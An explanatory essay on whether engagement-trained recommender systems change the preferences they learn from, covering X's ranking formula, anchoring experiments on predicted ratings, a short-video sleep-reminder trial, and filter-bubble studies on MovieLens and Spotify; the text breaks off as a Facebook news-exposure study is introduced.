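# Recommender systems that change the preferences they are trained to satisfy

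## What does it mean for a recommender to change what a person wants?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook, songs on Spotify or products on Amazon. Nobody could look through everything these services hold, so the recommender determines much of what a person can choose from. Companies mostly train their recommenders on engagement, meaning behaviour they can count, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits.

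*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which people's choices become the recommender's training data, and the recommender's output then influences their next choices. If people's preferences stayed the same, the loop would only make the recommender better at finding them. But what people see may also change what they want. The recommender would then be learning to satisfy preferences that it is also changing, and a company could unintentionally end up with users who want whatever keeps them on the service longest. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied whether this happens. Understanding their work requires knowing what a modern recommender computes and what would count as changing a preference.

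### How a feed gets made

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the ranking code for For You, the feed that users see by default. It released code in March 2023, in January 2026, and again in August 2026, in a far larger release that included the weights it gives to different reactions. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X held back the systems that use Grok, its in-house language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

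The first step in making a feed is gathering candidate posts. In the documentation for a May 2026 update, X (2026) describes two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into long lists of numbers of the same length, and retrieves the posts whose numbers line up best with the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, and posts with muted keywords or from blocked authors. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts per request.

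Phoenix then uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict how the user will respond to a candidate post. It takes in the post and the user's recent engagement, and estimates the probability of each action the user might take on the post. The May documentation lists fifteen such actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author, muting and reporting. The August version has about sixty, plus estimates such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

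X then collapses these predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In X's August weights, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", about −59 for a mute, and −234 for a report.

A small calculation with invented probabilities shows how the sum behaves. Say a pleasant holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like from some user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. Its score from these three terms is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. A provocative post about parking has only a 4% chance of a like, but a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report: 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.117, or about 0.103. The provocative post ranks higher, although this user is less likely to like it and five times as likely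 to report it. (The weights multiply predictions for one viewer, not running totals. A widely repeated claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. Rare actions need big weights to matter at all.)

After summing a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account. It cuts the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%. It also removes some posts that are too similar to each other. The code shows 35 posts but selects the top 50, because some will fail a final visibility check.

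The weights change over time, so the August values may not stay current. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the 2023 weight for a reply as 13.5 and confirms that the score was still additive after the rewrite. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two further models, one to predict viewing time more accurately and one to retrieve posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that X has not disclosed how much these will count relative to the existing signals.

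A user's reactions affect later feeds through a faster and a slower route. The faster route is the user's own history, since today's replies become input to the model the next time it builds that user's feed. The slower route is retraining. X continuously trains the production version of Phoenix on fresh data from its users, so the model's predictions from a given history also change with how people have recently responded to earlier feeds.

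This procedure does not measure what a person wants. The model summarises each user with whatever numbers help predict replies and likes. If a user's predicted chance of replying to parking quarrels rises over six months, the score rises too, regardless of why the prediction changed.

### Four ways to the same click rate

Suppose the users of a video app click on 10% of the baking videos they are shown in January and 20% in June, and the company retrains its recommender every night in between. The app may have given people a taste for baking, but the following four explanations fit the figures equally well.

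The recommender may only have learned more about tastes users already had. Suppose the app's users open 20% of the bread videos they are shown and none of the cake decorating videos. In January the recommender can't distinguish the two and shows equal numbers of each, so users open 10% of the baking videos they are shown. By June it has learned the difference and shows only bread videos. The rate doubles, even though nobody wants to watch bread videos more than they did in January.

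People may also choose baking videos more often because the menu changed. Suppose each baking video used to appear beside a football clip, and people choose each option in proportion to how much they want it, with weights of 1 for the baking video, 5 for the football clip and 4 for scrolling past both. They then choose baking one time in ten. When the football season ends and the clips disappear, the weights for baking and scrolling past are still 1 and 4, so people choose baking one time in five. If the clips return, the rate drops back to one in ten.

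Perhaps the mix of users has changed. In January a quarter of them are keen bakers who open 25% of the baking videos they see, while the rest open 5%, so the average is 10%. Over the spring a popular baking channel moves to the app and brings its followers, until keen bakers make up three quarters of the audience. The average is now 20%, though each person behaves as before.

Finally, users' taste for baking videos may have grown. In this case, the users and the menu are the same as in January, with football still included. If the users' taste for baking videos rises from 1 to 2.25 while their tastes for the other two options stay at 5 and 4, baking gets 2.25 out of every 11.25 choices, which is again 20%.

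Only this last story involves a change of preference, and even here the recommender need not be the cause, since a baking contest on television could have had the same effect. Induced preference shift is the change the recommender adds, compared with how the same people would have changed under some baseline. A recommender can also change its audience without changing anyone's tastes. If it had bored the football fans until they left, it would have altered its audience and therefore its future training data, which is one example of what machine-learning researchers call auto-induced distributional shift.

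In real services, several of these usually happen at once. An app that shows people more bread because they click on bread has learned something about them and changed the menu, and the extra exposure may or may not make them like bread more.

### What "preference" can mean

The story about taste relied on the word "want," which can refer to at least three things. A feed could change one of them without changing the others.

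In the thinnest sense, what a person wants is whatever they pick from the options in front of them at a given moment. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and one that a person reports when asked a stated preference. Facebook now collects both. Meta's own announcement, *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), describes ranking systems that infer interests from likes, comments and viewing, "among thousands of other signals", and introduces tools that let users type what they want more or less of. Users would have little reason to type such requests if their clicks already showed everything they wanted.

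X's "not interested" button gives users a crude way to say what they don't want. But the ranking formula treats pressing the button as one more behaviour to predict, and the model estimates how likely each user is to press it.

A person's preference can mean what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would endorse after some thought, with decent information and away from their phone. Someone might watch strangers argue until one in the morning, yet tell the app they want cookery and no more quarrels. After a week's holiday, the same person might decide that they do want some political argument, but less of it and earlier in the day. It would be odd to call any of these a mistake about the "real" preference, since they answer different questions. So when someone claims that a recommender changed a person's preferences, it matters which sense they mean, because late-night sessions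 can grow longer while the person's stated wish and considered judgement stay the same.

The sense this subject mostly needs is how much a person wants one kind of item over another at a given time. That is narrower than "whatever drives clicks", and it leaves out some close neighbours:

- A belief is a view about how things are, and evidence can correct it. A man who reads that homemade bread costs half as much as shop bread may start opening baking videos, yet what he wants (cheap food) is the same as before.
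- Moods pass. A wet week may send people to comforting videos, and the effect goes when the weather does.
- A habit is behaviour that a cue sets off. Someone who opens the app whenever they sit down on the bus, and taps the first familiar thumbnail, can keep doing so long after the videos have stopped giving them any pleasure.

Habits, beliefs and preferences overlap. Habits can grow into likings, and a political opinion is typically part belief about what a policy would do and part preference about what should happen, so an experiment that finds a shift in opinion may have changed either part. The distinctions still matter for choosing a remedy. Accurate information might correct a false belief that a feed has spread, but taking the app off the home screen might do more to break a habit.

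### Why clicks alone cannot show a changed taste

Nobody observes a preference. Researchers observe choices or answers and work backwards, and to do that they need a choice model, an assumed formula that turns preferences and a list of options into probabilities of choosing each one. A common formula, which Barlacchi and colleagues use for the choices that their simulated users make without the recommender, is the softmax:

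probability of choosing item i = e^(V_i/τ) ÷ the sum of e^(V_j/τ) over every item j the person is considering

V is how much the person values an item. The parameter τ (tau) sets how closely choices follow those values. When τ is near zero, the person almost always picks their favourite, and when it is very large, they pick almost at random. The 1, 5 and 4 in the football example are quantities of the form e^(V/τ).

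Inferring V from clicks is difficult because V and τ appear only as a ratio. Suppose every V on the January menu stays fixed but τ somewhat more than doubles, perhaps because people have started scrolling with the television on. Their choices become more random, football loses some of its lead, and baking's share rises from 10% to 20%. The click log would look the same if people had come to like baking more, so an analyst who assumes that τ is constant will mistakenly report a change of taste.

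The sum at the bottom of the formula runs over the items the person is considering, and the log doesn't record that set either. In their simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues give each user a changing set of known items and fix the probability that the user picks from the recommender's list instead of that set. On a real service, the analyst knows neither the set nor the probability. A listener who plays a recommended song may have been about to search for it anyway, or may never have heard of the band. Learning that a band exists is different from coming to like that sort of music, but the two can produce similar play counts.

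Better records can rule out some of the rival explanations. A company that stores the whole list it showed, not just the click, can compare choices from similar lists. Following the same accounts from January to June removes the effect of new users joining, and occasionally showing everyone a fixed sample of videos limits the effect of the recommender's better targeting. The remaining change is still a mixture of taste, belief, mood, habit and inattention, and the analyst can't tell from the log how much of it would have happened without the recommender.

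This is why a serious claim of preference change needs evidence that the feed does not supply. Researchers can, for example, ask people the same questions before and after they use the recommender, or have them choose from a list it had no part in making. People may misremember, adjust their answers to sound respectable, or have thoughts they wouldn't have had without the question. But click logs have different faults, so if both sources indicate the same change, the case for it is much stronger than with either alone.

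The other option is a randomised comparison. Researchers randomly assign users to different recommenders, so that outside influences such as the football season, the television contest and the wet week affect all groups about equally. A later difference between large groups is then very probably caused by the recommenders, but it may not be a difference in taste. If the researchers only count clicks inside the two feeds, the difference may reflect what each feed offered. If one recommender drives more people away, the users who remain in each group will no longer be comparable. The more convincing design combines the two options by randomising the feeds, giving everyone the same list or the same questions at the end, and keeping track of who left.

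Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe an ideal version of this comparison. The same cohort of users lives under each of three recommenders: one that never changes its rule, one that pursues only the next reaction, and one that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that can aim at total engagement over a long period. They then compare where each recommender leaves the cohort's preferences, for instance on a scale from dry journalism to sensationalised news. No one can live through three histories, so in practice randomly drawn groups have to stand in for the single cohort, or a model has to simulate it. The choice of recommenders also limits what the comparison can show. A trial of only two recommenders that pushed people equally hard towards sensational news would find no difference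 between them. Because tastes drift anyway as people age and fashions change, researchers also want an estimate of natural preference shift, the change to expect without the recommender's steering.

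## Do recommendations change people's tastes in controlled experiments?

Laboratory experiments can keep the available items fixed, which live services rarely do. In one long series of experiments, researchers kept the item the same and changed only the predicted rating shown beside it, such as four stars out of five. Many recommenders display these predictions to tell users how much they will like something. Users then add their own ratings, which become training data.

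### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People mostly repeated their earlier ratings when they saw no prediction. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, their new rating tended to move in the same direction. Users could still detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

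These people were working from memory, and someone who can't recall how good a film was might sensibly rely on the predicted rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, removed most of that uncertainty by having people watch or read something in the laboratory and rate it straight away. They tested whether the prediction would still act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

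*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper by the same team, describes the first of their three experiments. The team analysed data from 206 people who all watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them saw a made-up prediction, presented as a recommender's, that they would give the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. Some saw the prediction before the episode and others afterwards, and some also read that the recommender was in an early stage of development. A control group saw no prediction. Each of the seven groups had 28 to 31 people.

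*Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, the slides for a later talk by the team, reports that people who saw 4.5 gave significantly higher ratings than people who saw 1.5. Almost all of the gap came from the low number, and the high number did not raise ratings significantly above the control group's. Showing the number before or after the episode made no significant difference. Among people who read the warning that the system was unfinished, the high and low groups no longer differed significantly.

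The second experiment used a real recommender. Each participant watched a show they had never seen, for which the system predicted a rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The researchers displayed the unaltered prediction, the prediction plus 1.5 stars, the prediction minus 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Participants again gave higher ratings after seeing inflated predictions than after seeing deflated ones. Showing the unaltered prediction had no detectable effect compared with showing nothing.

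An experiment with jokes measured the effect more finely, since one person can rate dozens in a sitting. Participants rated fifty jokes, and the recommender used those ratings to predict how they would rate fifty others. For each of the others, participants saw either no prediction or one that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. When the prediction was shifted down or up by the full 1.5 stars, ratings ended up 0.53 stars below or above the recommender's real prediction. The effect was linear, with ratings moving about 0.35 stars for every star of shift.

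Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues report the same slope for films, television, songs and jokes in their review *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. They also describe experiments with money at stake, in which participants listened to songs and then named the price they would pay, between 0 and 99 cents. One extra star in the displayed prediction raised that price by almost 20%.

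### What a shifted rating shows about taste

A lower rating for a sitcom could mean that the viewer enjoyed it less, that they enjoyed it just as much but gave it a lower number, or that they now like sitcoms less. Only the last is a changed preference, in the sense of wanting one kind of item over another.

Predicted ratings shown after viewing pulled people's own ratings towards them about as much as those shown beforehand, even though they came too late to affect enjoyment during the viewing. This favours the idea that people adjusted their answer rather than their enjoyment, although with groups of thirty only a large difference between the two timings could have been detected. People also seem to have treated the prediction as advice, because they gave it less weight when it came from an unfinished system. They would not have done so if any number on the screen worked equally well. The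 effect on the prices people gave for songs rules out simple carelessness, but each price was still a judgement of one song, made with the number in view.

These experiments end when the participant gives a rating or a price, so they don't show whether a person later wants more or fewer sitcoms. In their review, Adomavicius and colleagues list the effect after a day, a week or a month as an open question.

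When the team showed people a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings, it found no discernible bias in their later ratings. The feeds on X and short-video apps don't display a predicted rating beside each item, so if they change people's tastes, they probably don't do it through anchoring.

Anchoring matters for the loop between user and recommender because the biased ratings become training data. The experiments did not include that loop, and Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether the bias would accumulate or correct itself. A rough calculation with their slope suggests that the answer depends on where the error comes from. Suppose a viewer would, left alone, give three stars to every show of a certain type, and the system predicts four. The viewer gives 3.35. The system appears to have missed by 0.65 when it really missed by 1, so it looks more accurate than it is.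 But if it uses each rating as its prediction for the next such show, the viewer gives 3.12 and then 3.04, so an unintentional error fades.

Now suppose the company adds a star to every prediction because high predictions increase sales. The viewer's first answer is 3.35 again, but the next prediction is 4.35, and the viewer answers 3.47. The answers level off at about 3.54, so the added star makes this viewer's ratings permanently about half a star too high. This assumes that the slope stays at 0.35 and that the system treats each rating as the viewer's true opinion. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) called it "very problematic" to correct ratings afterward with an algorithm, most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. Changing the display works better. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of showing a prediction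 and found that graphics produced less bias than numbers, though no design removed it.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

To learn whether exposure itself changes what people want, researchers need to alter the feed, end the change, and keep measuring. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) did this with data from one of China's largest short-video platforms, which more than 400 million people use every day. A typical user receives about 400 videos daily, watches about 120 for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app.

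In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign against late-night scrolling. Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time for bed. The platform then boosted these clips for a randomly chosen 10% of its registered users and kept the other 90% as a control group.

The boost was a small change to the ranking formula. Like X's, this recommender ranks candidate videos by a score, which here depends partly on the time of day. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a constant to the score of any sleep reminder for users in the treatment group, so a reminder that would otherwise have ranked too low could reach their feeds. The boost switched off for each user after one reminder, so the campaign showed each person at most one extra clip.

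Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The treatment group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher.

These averages include the large majority of the treatment group who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on the people the boost reached, finding increases of 13.5% in total use and 93% in late-night use. The 93% figure probably overstates the percentage increase, because it divides the extra use by the average for all users, many of whom never open the app at night, whereas the people who received a reminder were by definition awake and scrolling.

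Two checks suggest that the boost caused the difference. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, and so could not be affected by the boost, used it equally in both groups. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, was also the same. However, among people with no late-night use in the week before the campaign, the treatment group used the app about 2% less at night, the opposite of the main result. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the reminder may have worked on a few people who did not already use the app late at night.

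When the campaign ended, the platform removed the boost. Total use in the treatment group stayed 0.8% to 1.0% above the control group's for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from it. Late-night use stayed higher for all eight weeks that the researchers followed. By their weekly measure, it was 13.8% above the control group's in the campaign week and 3.6% above in the last week.

### The authors' explanation

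Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally corrected the recommender's estimate of some users' tastes. In their account, these users had always liked celebrity videos more than the recommender estimated. Because the estimate was low, they saw few such videos and so gave the system little evidence that it was wrong. The campaign showed them a clip, their response revealed the missed demand, and the system kept recommending related videos after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

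Their formal model has a user with a fixed taste θ (theta) for celebrity content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a recommender whose estimate m sets how much of the feed that content fills. The user watches more as the match improves:

match = 1 − (θ − m)²

New evidence moves the estimate from m part of the way towards the true value θ, to m + ω(θ − m), where ω (omega) is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more informative. Retraining takes resources, so the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Smaller moves fall in the paper's "inaction zone".

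With the paper's illustrative values of θ = 0.9 and m = 0.5, the match is 0.84. I assume a threshold of 0.1. If ordinary use gives ω = 0.1, the estimate moves only from 0.5 to 0.54, which is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same indefinitely. If the campaign's evidence gives ω = 0.875, the estimate rises to 0.85, the platform changes the feed, and the match rises to 0.9975. The temporary campaign therefore produces a lasting increase in viewing.

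This model assumes that the campaign did not change people's tastes, so θ stays constant. It shows that the results could have arisen without such a change, but not that they did.

### Did the campaign find a taste or create one?

Suppose a user watches 30% of the celebrity videos in her feed before the campaign and 60% afterwards. Perhaps the recommender had been showing her the wrong celebrity videos, and she would have watched 60% months earlier with better choices. Or perhaps seeing a favourite actor talk to her gave her a new interest in celebrities. In both cases, the recommender ends up correctly predicting that she will watch 60%, and her feed contains more celebrities.

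Luo and colleagues offer several reasons to prefer the first explanation. They argue that if the clips had merely persuaded or amused people, the effect would have faded once the clips disappeared. This argument counts against a passing novelty, but a new taste or habit can also last eight weeks.

Their next argument is based on what appeared in the feed. After the campaign, treated users received relatively more videos in categories that had tended to appear in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment. Relative to their previous shares, games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. The change shows that the recommender responded to something, but it would respond the same way to a newly created taste as to a newly discovered one.

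The make-up of the feed also only partly fits the explanation that the campaign revealed hidden demand for celebrity entertainment. That category's share of the feed rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks afterwards, from 2.03% to about 2.04%. Control users were already receiving around eight celebrity videos a day, so the system had already had plenty of chances to learn how much the average user liked them. The estimates are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treats each day of a user's viewing as a separate observation, although one person's days resemble each other. The headline increases in the campaign week are large enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but some of the small shifts between categories may not be.

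The best test in Luo and colleagues' paper separates what the recommender served from how users responded. It uses the conversion rate, which is the number of videos people played divided by the number recommended. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this rate should have risen most for celebrity videos and closely related categories. It rose in almost every category, and the size of the increase had no significant link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender had become better at picking individual videos within each category.

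The result counts against a new taste for celebrities in particular, but not against a general change in how people use the app, since somebody who has got into the habit of scrolling in bed may watch more of whatever comes up. Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully exclude a stronger general attachment to the platform. They point out that live-stream viewing did not rise, and that one boosted clip among 400 daily videos is a very weak advertisement. Both points are fair, but a single clip is also very weak evidence for a recommender to learn from, so a change in the users and a change in the recommendations are both surprising explanations.

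Finally, the authors compare users by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. By their account, the effects should be largest for users who had received a middling amount, because the recommender had some evidence of their interest but was unsure. The celebrity share of the feed rose most for these users, by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second and third of five groups. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, and they shrink or change sign when the authors look only at the first twenty videos, so this comparison adds little to the case.

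Late-night habit seems to deserve more attention than Luo and colleagues give it. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so if the campaign left some people scrolling at 2 a.m. more often, their overall feed would shift towards whatever the platform serves at that hour, without any discovery about their tastes. That would also fit the finding that late-night use stayed high after the increase in total use had faded. Luo and colleagues dismiss habit because it would repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the feed changed in a structured way, but a change in viewing hours could also change the feed in a structured way. They could check by comparing the two groups' feeds hour by hour.

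### A measurement that would separate the two

The experiment assigned people to groups at random but did not show both groups a common set of videos afterwards to compare them. The platform could insert a short, fixed set into everyone's feed, with celebrity clips, games, news and so on in the same order, and record how long people watch each video. If the campaign only gave the recommender information about people's tastes without changing them, the two groups should respond to this set identically, because their tastes would be the same and the recommender would not have chosen the videos.

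A recommender that finds a small existing taste may then strengthen it by recommending more of the same. The experiment should therefore include one test as soon as the campaign ends, before the recommender has retrained, and another at the end of the eight weeks.

| What happened | Same videos, right after the campaign | Same videos, eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender found an existing taste | No difference between groups | No difference |
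| The clip created a taste | Treated users watch more celebrity videos | Still more, if the taste lasts |
| The recommender found a taste, and its later feed strengthened it | No difference | Treated users watch more celebrity videos |

The platform could add a third group that receives the boosted clip but whose responses the recommender ignores. If the paper's explanation is right, this group's extra use should stop when the campaign does, because the recommender has learned nothing new. If it continues, the users themselves must have changed.

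Some ambiguity would remain even then. A person who had never tried celebrity videos and found that she enjoyed them would watch more of the fixed set, just like a person whose taste had changed. Whether she discovered a taste or the recommendations created one is partly a matter of wording, but few people could be in her position on a platform that already served most users celebrity videos every week.

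Viewing time also doesn't measure what people say they want. The platform ran the campaign because it thought some users were staying up too late, but Luo and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show how the campaign affected users' welfare. Researchers could ask both groups in a short survey whether they wanted to be watching at that hour.

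## Do recommenders narrow what people see and choose?

The sleep-reminder campaign added at most one clip to each person's feed, but the best-known claim about recommenders concerns the whole feed over many years. Eli Pariser, an American political activist, made it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He warned that personalisation would give each person "a unique universe of information", with fewer chance discoveries and more news that confirms what they already believe, a result he called "invisible autopropaganda".

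### Three claims under one name

Researchers have tested this idea many times, with conflicting results, partly because they were testing different things. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) found 116 empirical papers on filter bubbles in recommender systems and analysed 40 closely. Some researchers look for the bubble in what the system recommends, some in what users choose, and some in what users want.

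Suppose a music service stops recommending jazz to a listener who always skipped it. Her exposure has narrowed, but her choices and taste have not. If she sometimes played jazz before, her choices may have narrowed too, though she might still enjoy it as much at a friend's house. Her taste has narrowed only if she would now pass over jazz that she would once have picked from the same list.

Albert and colleagues selected papers to cover the variety of approaches, so their sample can't show how often researchers find a bubble. But several of their examples of research on narrowing taste use only simulated users. Most of the studies below measure exposure or choice.

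### Measuring variety

To say that someone's listening has narrowed, researchers need a number for its variety. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, use Shannon entropy, calculated from the share of a person's listening that goes to each category:

entropy = −Σ (share of category × ln(share of category))

Someone who plays only comedy podcasts scores 0. An even split between comedy and true crime scores 0.69, and an even split across all thirteen podcast categories Spotify had at the time would score 2.56.

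Other researchers use the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Barlacchi and colleagues apply it to how often a person consumes each item in their history. It is 0 if they consume every item equally often and approaches 1 if a few items dominate, so higher means less variety. This version ignores items the person has never tried. A listener who plays two songs fifty times each scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse, while one who plays one song 51 times and 49 others once each scores 0.49, despite having tried 25 times as many songs.

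A recommender can make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B instead, each person's consumption becomes more varied, but nobody consumes C or D. A recommender could also do the reverse, giving each person a narrow range of items that differs from everybody else's.

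### Films: people narrow without help

In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and colleagues studied MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive recommendations. They used the films' tags to measure how similar the films in a group were. They discarded each user's first fifteen ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn about new users. They also discarded ratings from the next three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

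Over time, the films that MovieLens recommended to a user became slightly more alike. The films users rated also became more alike, but GroupLens (2014), the research group that runs MovieLens, reports that this narrowing was smaller among users who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them.

The study did not assign people to follow or ignore recommendations. People who enjoy unfamiliar films have more reason to consult a recommender, and might have kept a broader range without it. Comparing each group's first and last ratings accounts for one group starting out more adventurous, but not for the groups' tastes developing differently for other reasons. The finding that people who took no recommendations also narrowed is more secure, and it means that narrowing over time doesn't prove a recommender caused it.

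Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, offer an explanation based on simulated users who don't know in advance how much they will like each item. A user who enjoys one item expects to enjoy similar ones, and so drifts towards them even without a recommender. In the simulation, recommendations reduced this drift by telling users about good items less similar to those they had enjoyed. Recommendations also made users' choices more alike, because the system pointed many users to the same items.

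People don't necessarily object to a narrow range. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) report in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* that many of the film fans they asked found narrow recommendations useful.

### Podcasts: more listening and less variety

Holtz and colleagues used a randomised experiment. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify placed a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" second from the top of the home screen for 852,937 paying users who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network chose the shelf's ten podcasts based on the user's demographic details and music listening. The rest saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

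The personalised shelf raised podcast listening by 28.9%, from about 77 to 99 streams per thousand users. Almost all of the increase came from more people trying a podcast. Among people who played at least one, each person's listening was less varied in the personalised group, with average entropy 11.5% lower. Listeners in that group also differed more from each other, by about 6% on the researchers' measure. Holtz and colleagues call this combination "Balkanization".

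The fall in individual variety is hard to interpret because the personalised shelf attracted listeners who would otherwise have played nothing, so the two groups of listeners contain different kinds of people. Someone who goes from no podcasts to one hasn't narrowed their listening in any ordinary sense. If the researchers count everyone, scoring non-listeners as 0, entropy is 21% higher in the personalised group.

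Holtz and colleagues therefore estimate the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and find that their entropy fell by 0.070, slightly less than the drop from an 80/20 split between two categories to an 85/15 split. The researchers can't observe who these people are, so they infer it from age, gender and how long each person has had an account. They assume that newcomers would listen as broadly as others with the same three characteristics. If newcomers attracted by a single appealing show listen more narrowly, the estimated effect on the others will include some of that difference.

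The number of category tags on a podcast also affects the measured diversity. Holtz and colleagues divide each stream equally among a podcast's tags, so one episode of a show tagged as comedy, educational, family and stories gives a listener an entropy of 1.39, while ten different shows tagged only as true crime give 0. They say they can't rule out that part of the measured narrowing comes from the personalised shelf recommending podcasts with fewer tags.

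The control group also had a recommender, a cruder bestseller list that gave the same ten podcasts to everyone of the same gender, age group and country. This probably explains part of why listeners in that group were more alike than those who got personalised suggestions. The experiment can show that personalised suggestions led to less varied listening than the bestseller list, but it can't compare either of them with having no suggestions.

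### Did the podcast shelf change tastes?

Holtz and colleagues also looked at listening that began in parts of the app the experiment did not alter, such as search and the user's library. The personalised group played 10.5% more podcasts there, and among people who played any there, the variety was 3.3% lower in the personalised group. The researchers take this as a sign that personalised recommendations could affect preferences.

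A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the shelf, followed it, and played the next episode from their library. Spotify recorded that as a stream from outside the home screen, even though the shelf had recommended the show. The researchers could have separated this from a change of taste by leaving out any podcast that had appeared on the person's shelf and checking whether the difference remained.

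After the experiment, the differences between the groups shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, including for listening outside the home screen. Spotify gave everybody the personalised shelf in late May, which makes the comparison less useful from then on, but the effects were already fading. In the sleep-reminder campaign, by contrast, late-night use stayed higher for at least eight weeks. One difference is that the Chinese platform's recommender kept learning from users' responses, while Spotify chose its podcast suggestions before the experiment and didn't update them. The Spotify experiment therefore tested recommendations without the feedback loop that is supposed to make filter bubbles grow.

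Other field experiments have found different effects on variety. Holtz and colleagues describe an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen on a news website, where personalisation reduced the variety of what individuals read, even in sections that weren't personalised. Lee and Hosanagar found that adding recommendations left individual variety the same or slightly greater, but reduced variety across all customers. Lee and Hosanagar counted individual products and Holtz and colleagues counted categories, so their results could differ even if users behaved identically. Someone who buys six different thrillers instead of three has bought more products but no more categories.

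### The diversity paradox in simulation

Researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for cases where recommendations make each person's choices more varied but concentrate the whole population's choices on fewer items. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that whether each person's choices become more varied depends on when researchers measure them.

Researchers built simulated shoppers and listeners from real purchase records on Amazon and listening records on the music site Last.fm, then ran eight types of recommender for 24 simulated months. Across runs, they varied the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list from 0 to 1. Users who relied more on recommendations generally ended up with more evenly spread consumption, most clearly on Last.fm. On Amazon, the whole population's purchases became more concentrated, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95 for the recommender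 with the sharpest effect.

But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each run month by month, individual consumption became steadily less even. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is temporary and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

Their own results cast doubt on the recommender's role in this. The decline occurred at every probability they tried, including 0, at which users ignored the recommender, and it followed a similar course throughout. A likely cause is the way the simulated users choose for themselves. The simulation fills 40% of their options with items from their own history and another 40% with items that are popular overall, so they would often repeat earlier choices even without a recommender. The Gini coefficient rises when people return to their favourites, whether or not they also try new things. As with MovieLens, the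 recommender's effect is the difference between how fast people narrow with recommendations and without them, and here that difference seems to be small or zero.

### News: friends, ranking and clicks

In political news, a bubble would mean seeing little from the other side. In 2015, three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, tried to separate its causes in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave their political leaning on their profiles, and compared the news each user's friends shared, the news Facebook's ranking showed the user, and the news the user clicked on.

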